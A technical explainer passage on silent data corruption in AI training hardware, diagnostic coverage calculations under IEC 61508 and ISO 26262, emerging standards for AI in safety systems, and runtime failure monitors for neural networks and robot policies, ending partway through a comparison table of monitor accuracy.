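*Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) puts the rate of silent corruption in Meta's fleet at about one machine in 1,000. At that rate, a job that runs on 2,000 machines has an 86 per cent chance of including at least one affected machine. The same paper gives an expected rate of one event every one to two weeks in large AI training runs. This is consistent with Meta's report on training Llama 3 on 16,384 graphics processors (GPUs), which attributed six interruptions in 54 days to silent corruption. That count includes only detected cases, so the true rate must be at least as high.

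Memory chips carry error-correcting codes, but *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) points out that silent corruption bypasses them. The codes protect a number while it is stored or moving. If the processor calculates the wrong number, the memory stores it with a valid code and detects no error.

The harm from one wrong bit depends on its position. In the usual 32-bit floating-point format, flipping the lowest bit of 0.5 changes it by about one part in eight million, while flipping the highest bit of its exponent turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Real defects often change several bits at once. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) injected faults into a simulated GPU for more than three million simulator hours and found that single-bit flips were a minority of the bit-flip errors. Tests that flip one bit at a time may therefore be a poor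 measure of how well a detector works. The simulation does not show how often such defects occur in real GPUs.

In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), Jeffrey Ma and colleagues trained language models on machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn because of silent corruption, and compared the results with those from healthy machines. Most errors in individual calculations were small, but the models could still end up with different weights, and in some cases the training error jumped.

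*TrainSDC* (2026) tests a detector that runs during training. One part recalculates a piece of the model's attention mechanism, which determines how strongly each word affects the others, and a second part applies a threshold to the signal passing through the network. If either raises an alarm, the system repeats the training step before updating the model. The researchers injected 403 faults of each size into each of two small models:

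| Numbers corrupted by the fault | Detected in Llama 3.2-1B | Detected in Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43 per cent | 41 per cent |
| 1,000 | 84 per cent | 69 per cent |
| 100,000 | 86 per cent | 78 per cent |

The detector raised one false alarm in 1,628 healthy steps. At that rate, a million steps would produce about 600 false alarms, far more than the expected number of real events, but each would require repeating only one step, adding about 0.06 per cent to the run. Because false alarms add so little work, the threshold could be made more sensitive, which might catch more of the small faults.

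*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* uses a similar remedy. Its detector looks for harmful updates to the model and recalculates the latest step. Repeating a calculation works well against a passing disturbance, but a GPU with a permanent defect may get the same wrong answer twice. Aritheia, a public testing tool named in *From Tool State to Scientific Action* (2026), has each GPU run and evaluate its own checks, so the suspect hardware also determines the test result. Comparing results from two GPUs would avoid this but require doing the work twice.

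A model is harder to check when it is answering questions than when it is being trained. Training produces an error score that may jump after a bad step, but a single corrupted answer may look like an ordinary mistake.

### Fault reports that nobody can confirm

Self-tests also report faults that technicians cannot find. The ATSB searched Qantas's A330 maintenance records for 2003 to 2008 and found 116 fault messages from air-data units, apart from the three cases of spikes. Engineers removed the unit after 24 of these messages, and the manufacturer confirmed a fault in 12. According to the ATSB's interim report, *In-flight upset* (2009), maintenance checks found nothing wrong for most of the faults that pilots reported, and the units then worked without further trouble.

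The worldwide figures for A330s and A340s with this type of unit look better because they count only units that airlines sent back. In 2008, airlines removed a unit about once per 14,900 hours of operation, and the manufacturer confirmed a failure about once per 19,600 hours. These rates imply that the manufacturer confirmed a failure in about 76 per cent of the removed units and found no fault in the rest.

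A unit with no confirmed fault may still be defective. The unit from flight 72 passed every relevant test. Engineers tested its nine modules separately and exposed the unit to vibration and rapid temperature changes, but could not reproduce the spikes. Other units of the same model sometimes stopped sending data until someone switched them off and on again, so a technician who restarts such a unit before testing it removes the evidence of the fault.

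People respond less often to warnings that are frequently false. In an experiment published in 1995, the psychologists James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton gave participants a task to do while alarms of varying reliability went off. For about 90 per cent of participants, the share of alarms they responded to roughly matched the share that were true. An operator who responded this way to the Qantas messages, of which about one in ten led to a confirmed fault, would ignore about nine in ten, including most of the real ones. Pilots must follow procedures, so they would probably do better than the participants. But procedures help less when many messages arrive at once. At Three Mile Island more than 100 alarms sounded early in the accident, and the operators could not suppress the unimportant ones.

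The air-data unit from flight 72 had produced the same spikes on the same aircraft in September 2006. The pilots switched off its air data after about 30 minutes, and technicians realigned and tested the unit before returning it to service. The messages looked like a nuisance, and ATSB considers that there were good reasons not to investigate further at the time. Airlines' databases generally recorded the aircraft and the type of equipment but not the unit's serial number, so it was hard to spot a fault that returned months later, perhaps on another aircraft. ATSB considers that recording serial numbers would not have prevented the accident, because this unit's earlier faults were neither frequent nor unusual enough to stand out.

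## Calculating how many faults go undetected

Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous faults that automatic checks detect. The manufacturer of the air-data unit on Qantas flight 72 put this at 93.5 per cent for the unit's self-tests, but the figure did not allow for the spikes in the unit's data. Safety standards still call for such figures, which help determine how many shut-off valves a refinery has to buy and which chips a car maker can use in its brakes.

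### Detected and undetected failures

Take a controller that cuts the power to a robot arm if the arm moves too fast. A dangerous failure leaves the controller unable to cut the power. A safe failure cuts it when nothing is wrong. Engineers write the rate of dangerous failures as λD and split it into the part that automatic checks detect and the part they miss:

λD = λDD + λDU

diagnostic coverage = λDD / λD

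To find these rates, engineers list the ways each part can fail, estimate how often each happens and judge how many cases the checks would catch. A much simplified list for the controller might look like this, in failures per billion hours:

| Dangerous failure | Rate | Share detected | Undetected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory error | 500 | 99 per cent | 5 |
| Wrong calculation | 300 | 90 per cent | 30 |
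| Output stuck on | 150 | 90 per cent | 15 |
| Clock runs fast, so speeds seem lower | 50 | None | 50 |
| Total | 1,000 | 90 per cent | 100 |

The clock causes only 5 per cent of the dangerous failures but half of the undetected ones. If the engineers forgot to list it, the calculated coverage would rise to 95 per cent even though the controller would be no safer.

### The chance that a safety function is unavailable

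An undetected failure lasts until someone runs a full test of the function, usually at fixed intervals of T hours. At a time t after a test, the chance that the controller has failed without anyone knowing is about λDU × t, provided this is small. The chance rises in a straight line from zero to λDU × T, so its average is half the final value:

average unavailability = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ λDU t dt = λDU T / 2

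The controller has a dangerous failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour and 90 per cent coverage, so its rate of undetected dangerous failures (λDU) is 10⁻⁷ per hour. With one full test a year (8,760 hours), the average unavailability is 10⁻⁷ × 8,760 / 2, or about 4.4 × 10⁻⁴. If the arm moves too fast at a random moment, the controller will fail to stop it about once in 2,300 times. Just before each test, the risk is twice as high.

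Lundteigen and Rausand, in *PFD formulas in IEC 61508*, describe the same quantity as a failure rate multiplied by the mean downtime. Detected failures also cause downtime if the arm keeps running during the repair. If each repair takes eight hours, they add 9 × 10⁻⁷ × 8, or 7.2 × 10⁻⁶, to this quantity. So detected failures make up nine-tenths of the total but cause less than 2 per cent of the downtime.

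A designer can also have the diagnostics cut the power themselves, so that only undetected failures remain dangerous. *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification* analyses this arrangement. Each detected failure then stops the robot, which happens about eight times a year in a fleet of 1,000 such robots. That is a minor drawback for a robot arm, but a drone cannot safely cut its power in flight.

The result is very sensitive to the claimed coverage. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, grades safety functions from level 1 to level 4, partly by their average unavailability:

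| Coverage | Undetected failures per hour | Average unavailability | Fails about once in | Level this figure would support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 per cent | 10⁻⁸ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 23,000 demands | 4 |
| 90 per cent | 10⁻⁷ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 2,300 demands | 3 |
| 60 per cent | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.8 × 10⁻³ | 570 demands | 2 |

If a manufacturer claims that a system detects 99 per cent of its own faults but it actually detects 60 per cent, undetected faults are 40 times as frequent as calculated. To compensate, the operator would have to run the full test every nine days instead of once a year.

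Adding a second controller does little to correct the error. Suppose either of two controllers can stop the arm. If they fail independently, both are down for an average of (λDU T)² / 3 of the time, which is 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ at 90 per cent coverage. But the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) adds a term for shared causes to its formula for redundant channels. If 5 per cent of failures are shared, this term is about 2.2 × 10⁻⁵, roughly 85 times the independent part. It is proportional to λDU, so if undetected faults are really 40 times as frequent, both controllers are down for at least 40 times as long as claimed.

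All these figures are correct only if the full test finds every fault. Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt (2016), in *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests*, call this assumption "overly optimistic for many applications", because a realistic test may mean deliberately disturbing a running chemical process, which can be impractical or dangerous. The 61508 Association's *Fault Tolerant Systems* (2023) therefore treats faults that the full test misses as a separate class. Suppose the yearly test on the robot controller reveals 90% of the undetected faults, and the rest remain until the operator replaces the unit after ten years. The average unavailability is then 0.9 × 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.1 × 4.4 × 10⁻³, or 8.3 × 10⁻⁴, almost double the original figure.

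The formula also applies only to functions that the machine rarely needs. A car needs its steering all the time, so a dangerous failure can do harm at once, before a yearly test could find it. For functions like this, engineers limit the rate of dangerous failures per hour, and they count a failure as detected only if the system can reach a safe state before the failure does harm. ISO's *Safety of machinery — Safety-related parts of control systems — Part 3* (2026) calculates such rates with Markov models, which give the probability of moving between states such as "working", "failed and detected" and "failed and undetected".

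### Who tests the monitor

A broken monitor, like the stuck status wire in the STAR example, is a latent fault. It does no harm until the machine also develops a fault that the monitor should have caught.

Suppose a motor controller and its monitor each fail at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, and the monitor, when working, detects 99 per cent of the controller's faults. If nobody tests the monitor for ten years, it will be out of action for about 4 per cent of that time on average. About 5 per cent of the controller's faults will then go undetected, five times the 1 per cent expected with a working monitor. If the machine tests the monitor every morning, the chance that the monitor is out of action at a given moment drops to about 1 in 80,000, and the share of faults that go undetected stays at about 1 per cent.

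Engineers can test a monitor by simulating a fault it should detect. At start-up, for example, the program can deliberately stop resetting its watchdog timer and check that the timer restarts the processor. A defect in this test could hide a failed watchdog, so the test would need its own test, which would need another. Designers usually don't add these further tests, because harm would already require three separate faults, namely a defective test, a failed watchdog and a fault the watchdog should have caught. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for electronic safety, likewise lets designers disregard combinations of three or more independent faults unless there is a particular reason to consider them. This reasoning does not apply to faults with a shared cause.

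The calculation should also include the monitor's own parts. If an external watchdog monitors a circuit board, *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification* says to add the watchdog's failure rates to the board's.

ISO 26262 sets separate targets for the two problems:

single-point fault metric = 1 − (rate of undetected faults that can cause harm on their own) / (rate of all faults in the safety-related hardware)

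latent-fault metric = 1 − (rate of latent faults) / (rate of all faults except those in the line above)

The targets depend on how much harm a failure could do, how often drivers are exposed to it and how well they could control it. Level D is the strictest and covers functions such as braking and steering. Some of the figures for levels B and C are recommendations.

| Level | Single-point fault metric | Latent-fault metric | Dangerous failures per hour |
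|---|---|---|---|
| B | At least 90 per cent | At least 60 per cent | Below 10⁻⁷ |
| C | At least 97 per cent | At least 80 per cent | Below 10⁻⁷ |
| D | At least 99 per cent | At least 90 per cent | Below 10⁻⁸ |

If a level D brake computer has 1,000 faults per billion hours, the percentages allow 10 of them to be undetected faults that could cause harm directly and 99 to be latent. A computer with five times as many parts could have 50 of the first kind and still reach 99 per cent, so the standard also limits the hourly rate. In a fleet of 100,000 cars that each drive 400 hours a year, a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour means one dangerous failure about every two and a half years.

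The single-point metric is easier to meet than it looks because its denominator includes harmless faults. If half of all faults are harmless, a system needs to detect only 98 per cent of the dangerous ones to score 99 per cent.

### Credit for failing safely

IEC 61508 has a similar measure, the safe failure fraction, where λS is the rate of safe failures:

safe failure fraction = (λS + λDD) / (λS + λDD + λDU)

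The chip maker Analog Devices' *Understanding Safe Failure Fraction* contrasts this with diagnostic coverage, which does not count failures that happen to lead to a safe state. A higher safe failure fraction can save a plant money. According to the refining magazine PTQ (2024), a plant that wants level 3 needs three shut-off valves in series if the valve's safe failure fraction is below 60 per cent, but only two if it is 60 per cent or more. Manufacturers have therefore always tried to prove that their valves reach 60 per cent.

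Manufacturers can raise the safe failure fraction without making the valve any safer. Suppose a valve without automatic checks has one safe and one dangerous failure per million hours, so its fraction is 50 per cent. If the manufacturer adds a part that fails safely once in two million hours, the fraction rises to 1.5 / 2.5, or 60 per cent. The valve now shuts the plant down needlessly more often and is just as likely to stick open, yet the plant can install one valve fewer. If the manufacturer instead eliminated all the safe failures, the fraction would fall to zero.

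Engineers have complained about the safe failure fraction (SFF) for years. *Safety Achieved by the Safe Failure Fraction (SFF) in IEC 61508* (Yoshimura and Sato, 2008) models its effect on the rate of hazardous events to test whether the rules based on it are valid. Lundteigen and Rausand discussed ambiguities in those rules. A functional-safety blogger who had trouble accepting that the measure might be flawed wrote *I Think I Might Be Losing My Faith in SFF* for Analog Devices.

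The split between safe and dangerous failures is often a guess, too. Analog Devices' *50% safe* discusses the common assumption that half of a chip's failures are safe. An example in ISO 26262 also makes this assumption, though some experts now disapprove of it. Under that assumption, 90 per cent coverage gives a safe failure fraction of 95 per cent. A chip maker can hardly make a better estimate without knowing where the chip will be used, because an output stuck at zero may stop a motor in one machine and release a brake in another.

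One advantage of the fraction is that if every failure rate is too low by the same factor, the error cancels out, whereas it carries straight through to the unavailability. IEC 61508 also lets designers avoid the fraction by following Route 2H, which relies on records of how the device has performed in service, with a confidence level of at least 90 per cent. These records seem much better evidence for a valve that thousands of plants already use, but a new design has none.

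### Breaking things on purpose

Most coverage figures start as an engineer's judgement. Engineers test them with fault injection, in which they deliberately cause faults by shorting a pin, flipping a bit in memory or corrupting a camera image, and count how many the checks detect.

If the true coverage is c, the chance of detecting all of n randomly drawn faults is cⁿ. For c = 0.99 and n = 299, that chance is just under 5 per cent. A team that injects 299 faults and detects every one can therefore claim coverage of at least 99 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. If the checks miss one, the team needs 473 faults in all to support the same claim. To claim at least 99.9 per cent coverage with the same confidence, the team must inject 2,995 faults and detect every one.

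This works only if the team injects each type of fault in proportion to how often it really occurs. The robot controller's true coverage is 90 per cent, but a team that only flips memory bits, the easiest fault to inject, will measure about 99 per cent. One that injects equal numbers of the four listed faults will measure about 70 per cent. If the team knows the real frequencies, it can correct for this by testing each type separately and weighting the results, but weighting can't account for a type of fault that nobody thought to inject.

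For self-driving cars, even the list has been patchy. Most public collections of degraded sensor data cover bad weather and little else, according to Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, published in November. They sorted the faults of cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) by cause, and released a free toolkit with 94 routines that imitate them in recorded data:

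| Cause | Routines | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 26 | A cracked lens |
| Environment | 34 | Dirt on the sensor's window |
| Calibration | 9 | A lidar knocked out of alignment |
| Software inside the sensor | 16 | Images that arrive late |
| Several causes at once | 9 | A cracked lens that lets in moisture, which then condenses |

Most faults in the toolkit come in four strengths. At the strongest, for example, camera images arrive eight frames (0.8 seconds) late, and a car on a motorway travels about 24 m in that time. The toolkit labels every corrupted frame with the fault, its strength and the part affected, so testers can measure how long a detector takes to respond, which they cannot do with the drone flight logs.

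Possenti and colleagues have not yet used the toolkit to test a detector, and they warn against deriving safety figures from such tests. They did not calibrate the fault strengths against real damaged sensors, so they regard results as "sensitivity evidence", meaning a test can show whether a detector copes worse as a fault gets stronger. The number of routines also does not reflect how often faults occur. A detector that catches 85 of the 94 does not necessarily have 90 per cent coverage, because the nine it misses might be the most common faults on the road.

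The classification is probably more useful at this stage than the numbers, because it points to faults that comparing sensors may not reveal. A lidar that has shifted on its mount, like the robot's knocked camera, still passes checks on its own health. When a worn scanner operates in fog, the gaps in its data can look like an ordinary cluttered scene.

### What the calculation leaves out

An ISO 26262 calculation would not include fog, because nothing in the sensor is broken. Car makers deal with fog under another standard, ISO 21448, which covers systems that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation. The brake computer's 99 per cent therefore covers only broken hardware.

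The formulas also leave out design errors, because they assume that parts break at random, at a rate someone can estimate from past failures. A software mistake is in every copy from the first day and causes a failure whenever the conditions that trigger it arise. The altitude error that destroyed Schiaparelli would have added nothing to λDU, because the inertial unit behaved as specified. Standards try to prevent such mistakes by prescribing reviews, tests and development methods. An auditor can check that a company followed them, but nobody can convert that compliance into a failure rate with much confidence.

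Neural networks fit the scheme worst. A network that mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow may be running on perfect hardware with intact memory, so the memory tests, the watchdog and the twin processors all find no fault. Engineers could instead measure the share of the network's mistakes that a monitor catches, but this share would depend on where the car drives. Suppose a monitor catches 95 per cent of mistakes in clear weather and 50 per cent in fog. If a tenth of the mistakes happen in fog, its overall coverage is about 90 per cent. If half do, coverage falls to about 72 per cent, even though the car has not changed.

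### Standards for AI in safety systems

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) distinguishes three uses of AI: inside a safety function, in equipment that a conventional safety function guards, and as a tool for designing safety functions. When a simple speed limiter guards a robot steered by a neural network, engineers can calculate the limiter's coverage in the usual way and need no failure rate for the network. They have no accepted way to calculate coverage when the network is itself the safety function. TR 5469 is a technical report, which describes methods but does not impose requirements. It was still in force in August 2026.

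Its intended successor, TS 22440, keeps the same three uses and will have separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. The comment period on a committee draft of the examples part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, closed on 11 April 2026, so companies probably won't be able to certify against the series soon.

Cars already have a standard for AI components, ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO published in December 2024. The standard extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to these components and covers both developing them and monitoring them on the road. A PAS is a provisional standard, and ISO has to decide by the end of 2027 whether to extend, replace or withdraw this one.

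Governments have moved faster on automated driving. The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted its first rules for fully driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two parallel texts. Regulation 185 will bind the countries that apply it, such as Japan and the members of the European Union. Global Technical Regulation 26 is for a wider group that includes the United States and China. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes it as a non-binding template that each country can choose to put into its own law.

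Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), UN News expected it to take effect in about a month, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027. China published its own mandatory standard the same day and will apply it to new models from July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations.

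The UN rules rely on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the rules prescribe no single performance figure. A manufacturer can include a coverage calculation in its safety case. An amendment proposed in June (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026) would have the manufacturer describe how the vehicle responds to failures, for instance with redundant or differently designed systems. The approval authority then judges whether the argument holds. By not requiring a single figure, the rules avoid implying a precision that learned systems could not support, but they depend heavily on the authority's skill.

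Regulators were still working on the gaps in October. A British paper collected by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) points out that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no provision for assessing them. Japan raised the problem of cars in which a single AI model does everything from seeing to steering. Investigators may be unable to reproduce such a model's mistake or find its cause, and because the model has no separate parts, there is no list of failures from which to calculate coverage.

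The rules also require manufacturers to monitor their vehicles in service and report significant safety events. Because this monitoring records what happens on the road, it can reveal faults that nobody listed, but only after vehicles have encountered them. Crashes are rare, so the European Commission has been looking for earlier signs of trouble. In data from 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, the distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

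## Monitors for neural networks in vehicles and robots

A neural network produces no error message when it makes a mistake. It turns input numbers into output numbers through a fixed series of multiplications, additions and simple non-linear steps, which run the same way whether the answer is right or wrong. Many networks also output a confidence score, but this comes from the same calculation as the answer.

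A classifier, for example, calculates a score z for each class and converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / sum over all classes j of exp(zⱼ)

The probabilities add up to 1 even if none of the classes fits. Suppose a network that can only answer "cat" or "dog" receives a picture of a bus and gives "cat" a score of 6 and "dog" a score of 1. Its confidence in "cat" is then 99.3 per cent, because the formula depends only on the difference between the two scores.

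Unfamiliar inputs can raise the network's confidence. The last layer calculates each score as a weighted sum of features, which are numbers that the earlier layers extract from the picture. If an unfamiliar picture doubles every feature, the scores become roughly 12 and 2, and the confidence rises to 99.995 per cent. Matthias Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that, in a common type of network, scaling up almost any input far enough pushes the confidence towards 100 per cent.

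In robotics, a policy is a network that turns camera images and other readings into movements. A vision-language-action model is a policy that also takes a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the plate". Some of these models build each movement from a series of tokens, each with its own probability. In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) tested whether these probabilities predict that the robot will fail its task. They compared four ways of combining the probabilities. Each method's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen failed attempt as more likely to fail than a randomly chosen successful one, so 50 per cent is equivalent to guessing. The scores ranged from 44 to 54 per cent with the model OpenVLA, and from 47 to 69 per cent with π0-FAST.

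### Unfamiliar inputs

Since the network's own confidence is a poor guide, engineers add a separate monitor. A common kind measures how far an input lies from the data that the network learned from. Before deployment, engineers run the training data through the network and record the average of the features, μ, and their covariance, Σ, which describes how they vary together. For a new input with features f, the monitor calculates the squared Mahalanobis distance:

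d² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

This has the same form as the Kalman filter's test, but it uses the training average instead of the prediction. As with the drone's two altimeters, an unusual combination of values raises the score far more than values that tend to rise together.

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) adapts this distance to policies that plan several movements at once. Its monitor calculates a separate distance for each planned movement and uses the largest. The policies start each plan from random noise, which also affects the features, so the monitor always uses the same noise.

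Other monitors train a network to recognise familiar data. In random network distillation, one network learns to copy the outputs of a second network whose weights are random and fixed. The copy is accurate on familiar data and usually poor elsewhere, so the copying error serves as a score for unfamiliarity. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduced logpZO, which learns to turn familiar observations into standard Gaussian noise. If a new observation turns into unusually large values, it is probably unfamiliar.

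### An unusual input can still get a right answer

All these methods produce warnings about the network's input, but a vehicle needs a warning when the network's output is wrong. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) defines a network's scope as the set of inputs on which it is correct. An ideal monitor would reject every input outside that set and none inside it. A detector of unfamiliar ("out-of-distribution") inputs rejects many that the network would get right and accepts some ordinary ones that it gets wrong.

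In one example, researchers brightened the pictures in a standard test set of animals and vehicles. The network was right on 93.7 per cent of the originals, 80.4 per cent at double brightness and 37.9 per cent at four times the brightness. It is not obvious at what brightness the pictures stop being familiar.

Suppose a detector that recognises brightening perfectly receives 10,000 original pictures and 10,000 at double brightness. It rejects all the brightened ones, although the network would get 8,040 of them right. It accepts all the originals, including 630 that the network gets wrong. So four in five of its rejections are unnecessary, and it still lets through 24 per cent of the network's errors.

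If only 1 per cent of the pictures were bright, the same perfect detector would miss 97 per cent of the errors, because nearly all would come from ordinary pictures. A test with equal numbers of ordinary and unusual inputs therefore makes such a detector look much more useful than it would be on a road where unusual inputs are rare.

Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect detector of unusual images on 27 sets of such images, with two networks for each set. When the images showed kinds of object that the network had no class for, every rejection was justified, but in most cases the detector still missed more than 7 per cent of the network's errors. It missed more errors, and also rejected many correct answers, when the images were altered or deliberately misleading versions of familiar ones. In a comparison of six real monitors, the one that caught the most errors was not the one that caught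 the most unusual inputs, so a designer who tests only for unusual inputs may choose the wrong monitor.

Combining this kind of check with another can help. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) look for a run of unfamiliar observations and also measure uncertainty about the robot's next movement. In their experiments, which covered only policies trained for a single task, the two measures together could distinguish a failure from a merely unfamiliar situation.

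### Disagreement between repeated answers

A monitor can also estimate uncertainty by measuring how much several answers to the same input differ. The answers can come from an ensemble of separately trained networks. Many robot policies choose movements partly at random, so a monitor can instead sample several plans from one policy.

The spread can be large when the plans would work and small when they would fail. Suppose a robot can move past a cup on either side. If five plans go 5 cm to the left and five go 5 cm to the right, the spread is large even though all ten would work. If all ten head for the wrong cup, the spread is close to zero.

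In Gu and colleagues' simulations, measures of spread averaged between 62 and 71 per cent on tasks that were new to the monitor, where guessing would score 50 per cent. Measuring spread requires extra plans, and drawing ten instead of one took the policy π0 about 1.5 times as long and π0-FAST 2.2 times as long.

### Consistency between sensors and over time

A monitor in a self-driving car can compare the obstacles reported by the camera software with those from lidar or radar. Pasquale Antonante, Luca Carlone and colleagues at MIT developed this idea in a series of papers from 2020, drawing on the theory of computers that test one another. Their diagnostic graph records which parts of the perception system each comparison depends on, so a pattern of failed comparisons points to a faulty part. The researchers tested it on Baidu's Apollo driving software in a simulator.

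Han and colleagues object that comparing sensors requires redundant ones, which can be expensive. They also point out that two different causes can make the same test fail, and that an error early in the perception software spreads to later stages. Comparing sensors therefore leaves ambiguity groups, which are sets of faults that the tests cannot tell apart. Han and colleagues try to reduce these groups by predicting how each possible fault would affect the tests.

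A robot policy can supply a consistency check of its own. It typically plans several movements ahead, carries out the first few and then plans again. The unused end of the old plan covers the same moments as the start of the new one, so the two should agree. Seligmann and colleagues calculate, for each direction of movement:

inconsistency = average difference between the two plans / range of movement in the new plan

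Suppose the old plan has the gripper at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 mm, and the new one has it at 12, 22, 32, 42 and 52 mm. The average difference is 2 mm and the range is 40 mm, so the inconsistency is 0.05. If the new plan goes the opposite way, from −10 to −50 mm, the inconsistency is 1.5. Dividing by the range makes the check stricter during slow, precise work, where a small difference matters more.

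A working robot sometimes changes its plan for good reasons, so the monitor averages inconsistencies over time. Each new score is 90 per cent of the previous one plus 10 per cent of the latest inconsistency. A single reversal raises the score from 0.05 to only about 0.2, but repeated reversals push it much higher.

They tested this check and the Mahalanobis distance with two policies on six real tasks, with roughly 80 attempts each. The consistency check averages 0.89 over the 12 results, and the distance 0.82, on a measure that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. A monitor that raises an alarm when either check does averages 0.86, less than the consistency check alone, because it raises the false alarms of both. The combination is still useful when nobody knows in advance which check will suit a task. It can also be faster. In simulation with one of the policies, it cut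 a penalised measure of detection time from 0.27 for the consistency check alone to 0.18.

Both checks can miss a robot that confidently does the wrong thing. Seligmann and colleagues give the examples of a policy that confidently stops and one that ignores its instruction.

### Progress towards the goal

A robot can fail while moving smoothly, and detecting such a failure requires checking whether the task is getting done. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, a monitor that combines two checks. The first looks for erratic movement by testing consistency over time. The second uses a vision-language model, a network that answers written questions about images, to judge whether the robot is making progress. Some failures may involve neither erratic movement nor a lack of progress, and Sentinel detects failures as they happen instead of predicting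 them.

Vision-language models are slow monitors. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model that judged the images from each attempt step by step took 2.3 seconds per step, compared with a thousandth of a second for a small network that reads the policy's internal activations. The vision-language model was also less accurate, at 71 per cent against 84 per cent.

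The rule for combining the model's judgements may be part of the problem, because it counted an attempt as a failure if the model judged even one frame to be a failure. If a model wrongly judged 1 per cent of frames to be failures, and did so independently for each frame, this rule would raise a false alarm in 63 per cent of successful attempts of 100 frames. Real errors would cluster, but the example shows why a single bad judgement should not decide the result.

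A progress check, like a check on a valve, has to measure the end state and not just the commands. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, use the example of a robot that must find a cup, wash it and put it away. The arm can make every washing movement correctly and still leave the cup dirty.

### The network's internal activations

A probe is a small network that reads the internal activations of a larger network and estimates whether the larger network's answer or action will be wrong. Gu and colleagues found that the activations of a vision-language-action model tend to move into the same region when the robot is failing, even on different tasks. They recorded attempts, labelled each as a success or a failure, and trained a probe to give high scores to the failures.

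One version of the probe gives each moment of an attempt a score between 0 and 1 and keeps a running total. Averaged over four simulated settings, it scored 78 per cent on tasks it had not trained on, compared with 74 per cent for the best other method. The probe adds less than a millisecond per step. But it needs examples of failures, which can be expensive or dangerous to collect, and it learns from labels that are partly wrong. If a robot carries a carrot perfectly and then drops it beside the bowl, the label "failed" also covers the good movements before the drop.

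Park and colleagues changed the training to deal with this. Their probe compares the most suspicious moment of a failed attempt with the most suspicious moment of a successful one:

penalty = max(0, m − highest score in failed attempt + highest score in successful attempt)

If the margin m is 0.5 and the highest scores are 0.6 and 0.4, the penalty is 0.3, and training adjusts the probe to widen the gap between those scores. Because this penalty depends only on the highest scores, the probe can give low scores to the early, normal part of a failed attempt. A second penalty encourages scores to stay higher after their sharpest rise than before it.

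### Setting the alarm threshold

Every monitor so far produces a score, and someone has to decide how high it may go before an alarm. Assuming Gaussian noise, as in the three-standard-deviation rule, makes little sense for the output of a probe. Most of the robot studies use conformal calibration instead, which sets the threshold by ranking scores from real attempts. In its simplest form it has three steps:

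1. Collect n successful attempts that the monitor did not train on, and note the highest score in each.
2. Choose the acceptable false-alarm rate, α.
3. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest and set the threshold at number (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With 99 attempts and an α of 5 per cent, the threshold is the 95th-lowest score. If a new successful attempt comes from the same conditions as the other 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 5 per cent chance of scoring above the threshold. This limit applies to the whole attempt, however many samples it contains and however closely they are related.

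Scores often rise and fall during a normal task, so Xu and colleagues let the threshold vary with time. They use some of the successful attempts to calculate the average score over time and the rest to determine how far above that average a normal attempt's score may rise.

The guarantee covers only false alarms. A monitor that gave each attempt a random score would also satisfy it, but it would detect only 5 per cent of failures. The 5 per cent false-alarm rate is also an average over many possible sets of calibration data. With 19 calibration attempts, the threshold is the highest of the 19 scores, and there is about a 14 per cent chance that the actual false-alarm rate is above 10 per cent.

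Above all, the guarantee assumes that new attempts resemble the calibration attempts. If a different lamp or a heavier cup shifts all the scores up, the ranking no longer limits false alarms.

### Detection rates and warning time

Park and colleagues compared most of these kinds of monitor on simulated household tasks, using conformal thresholds with α between 15 and 25 per cent. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes that cause no alarm, so guessing would score about 50 per cent.

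| Balanced accuracy, per cent | OpenVLA, familiar tasks | OpenVLA, new tasks | π0, familiar tasks | π0, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty from token probabilities | 51 | 49 | – | – |
| Mahalanobis distance | 67 | 51 | 79 | 63 |
| Spread of ten plans (EigenScore) | 66 | 67 | 69 | 61 |
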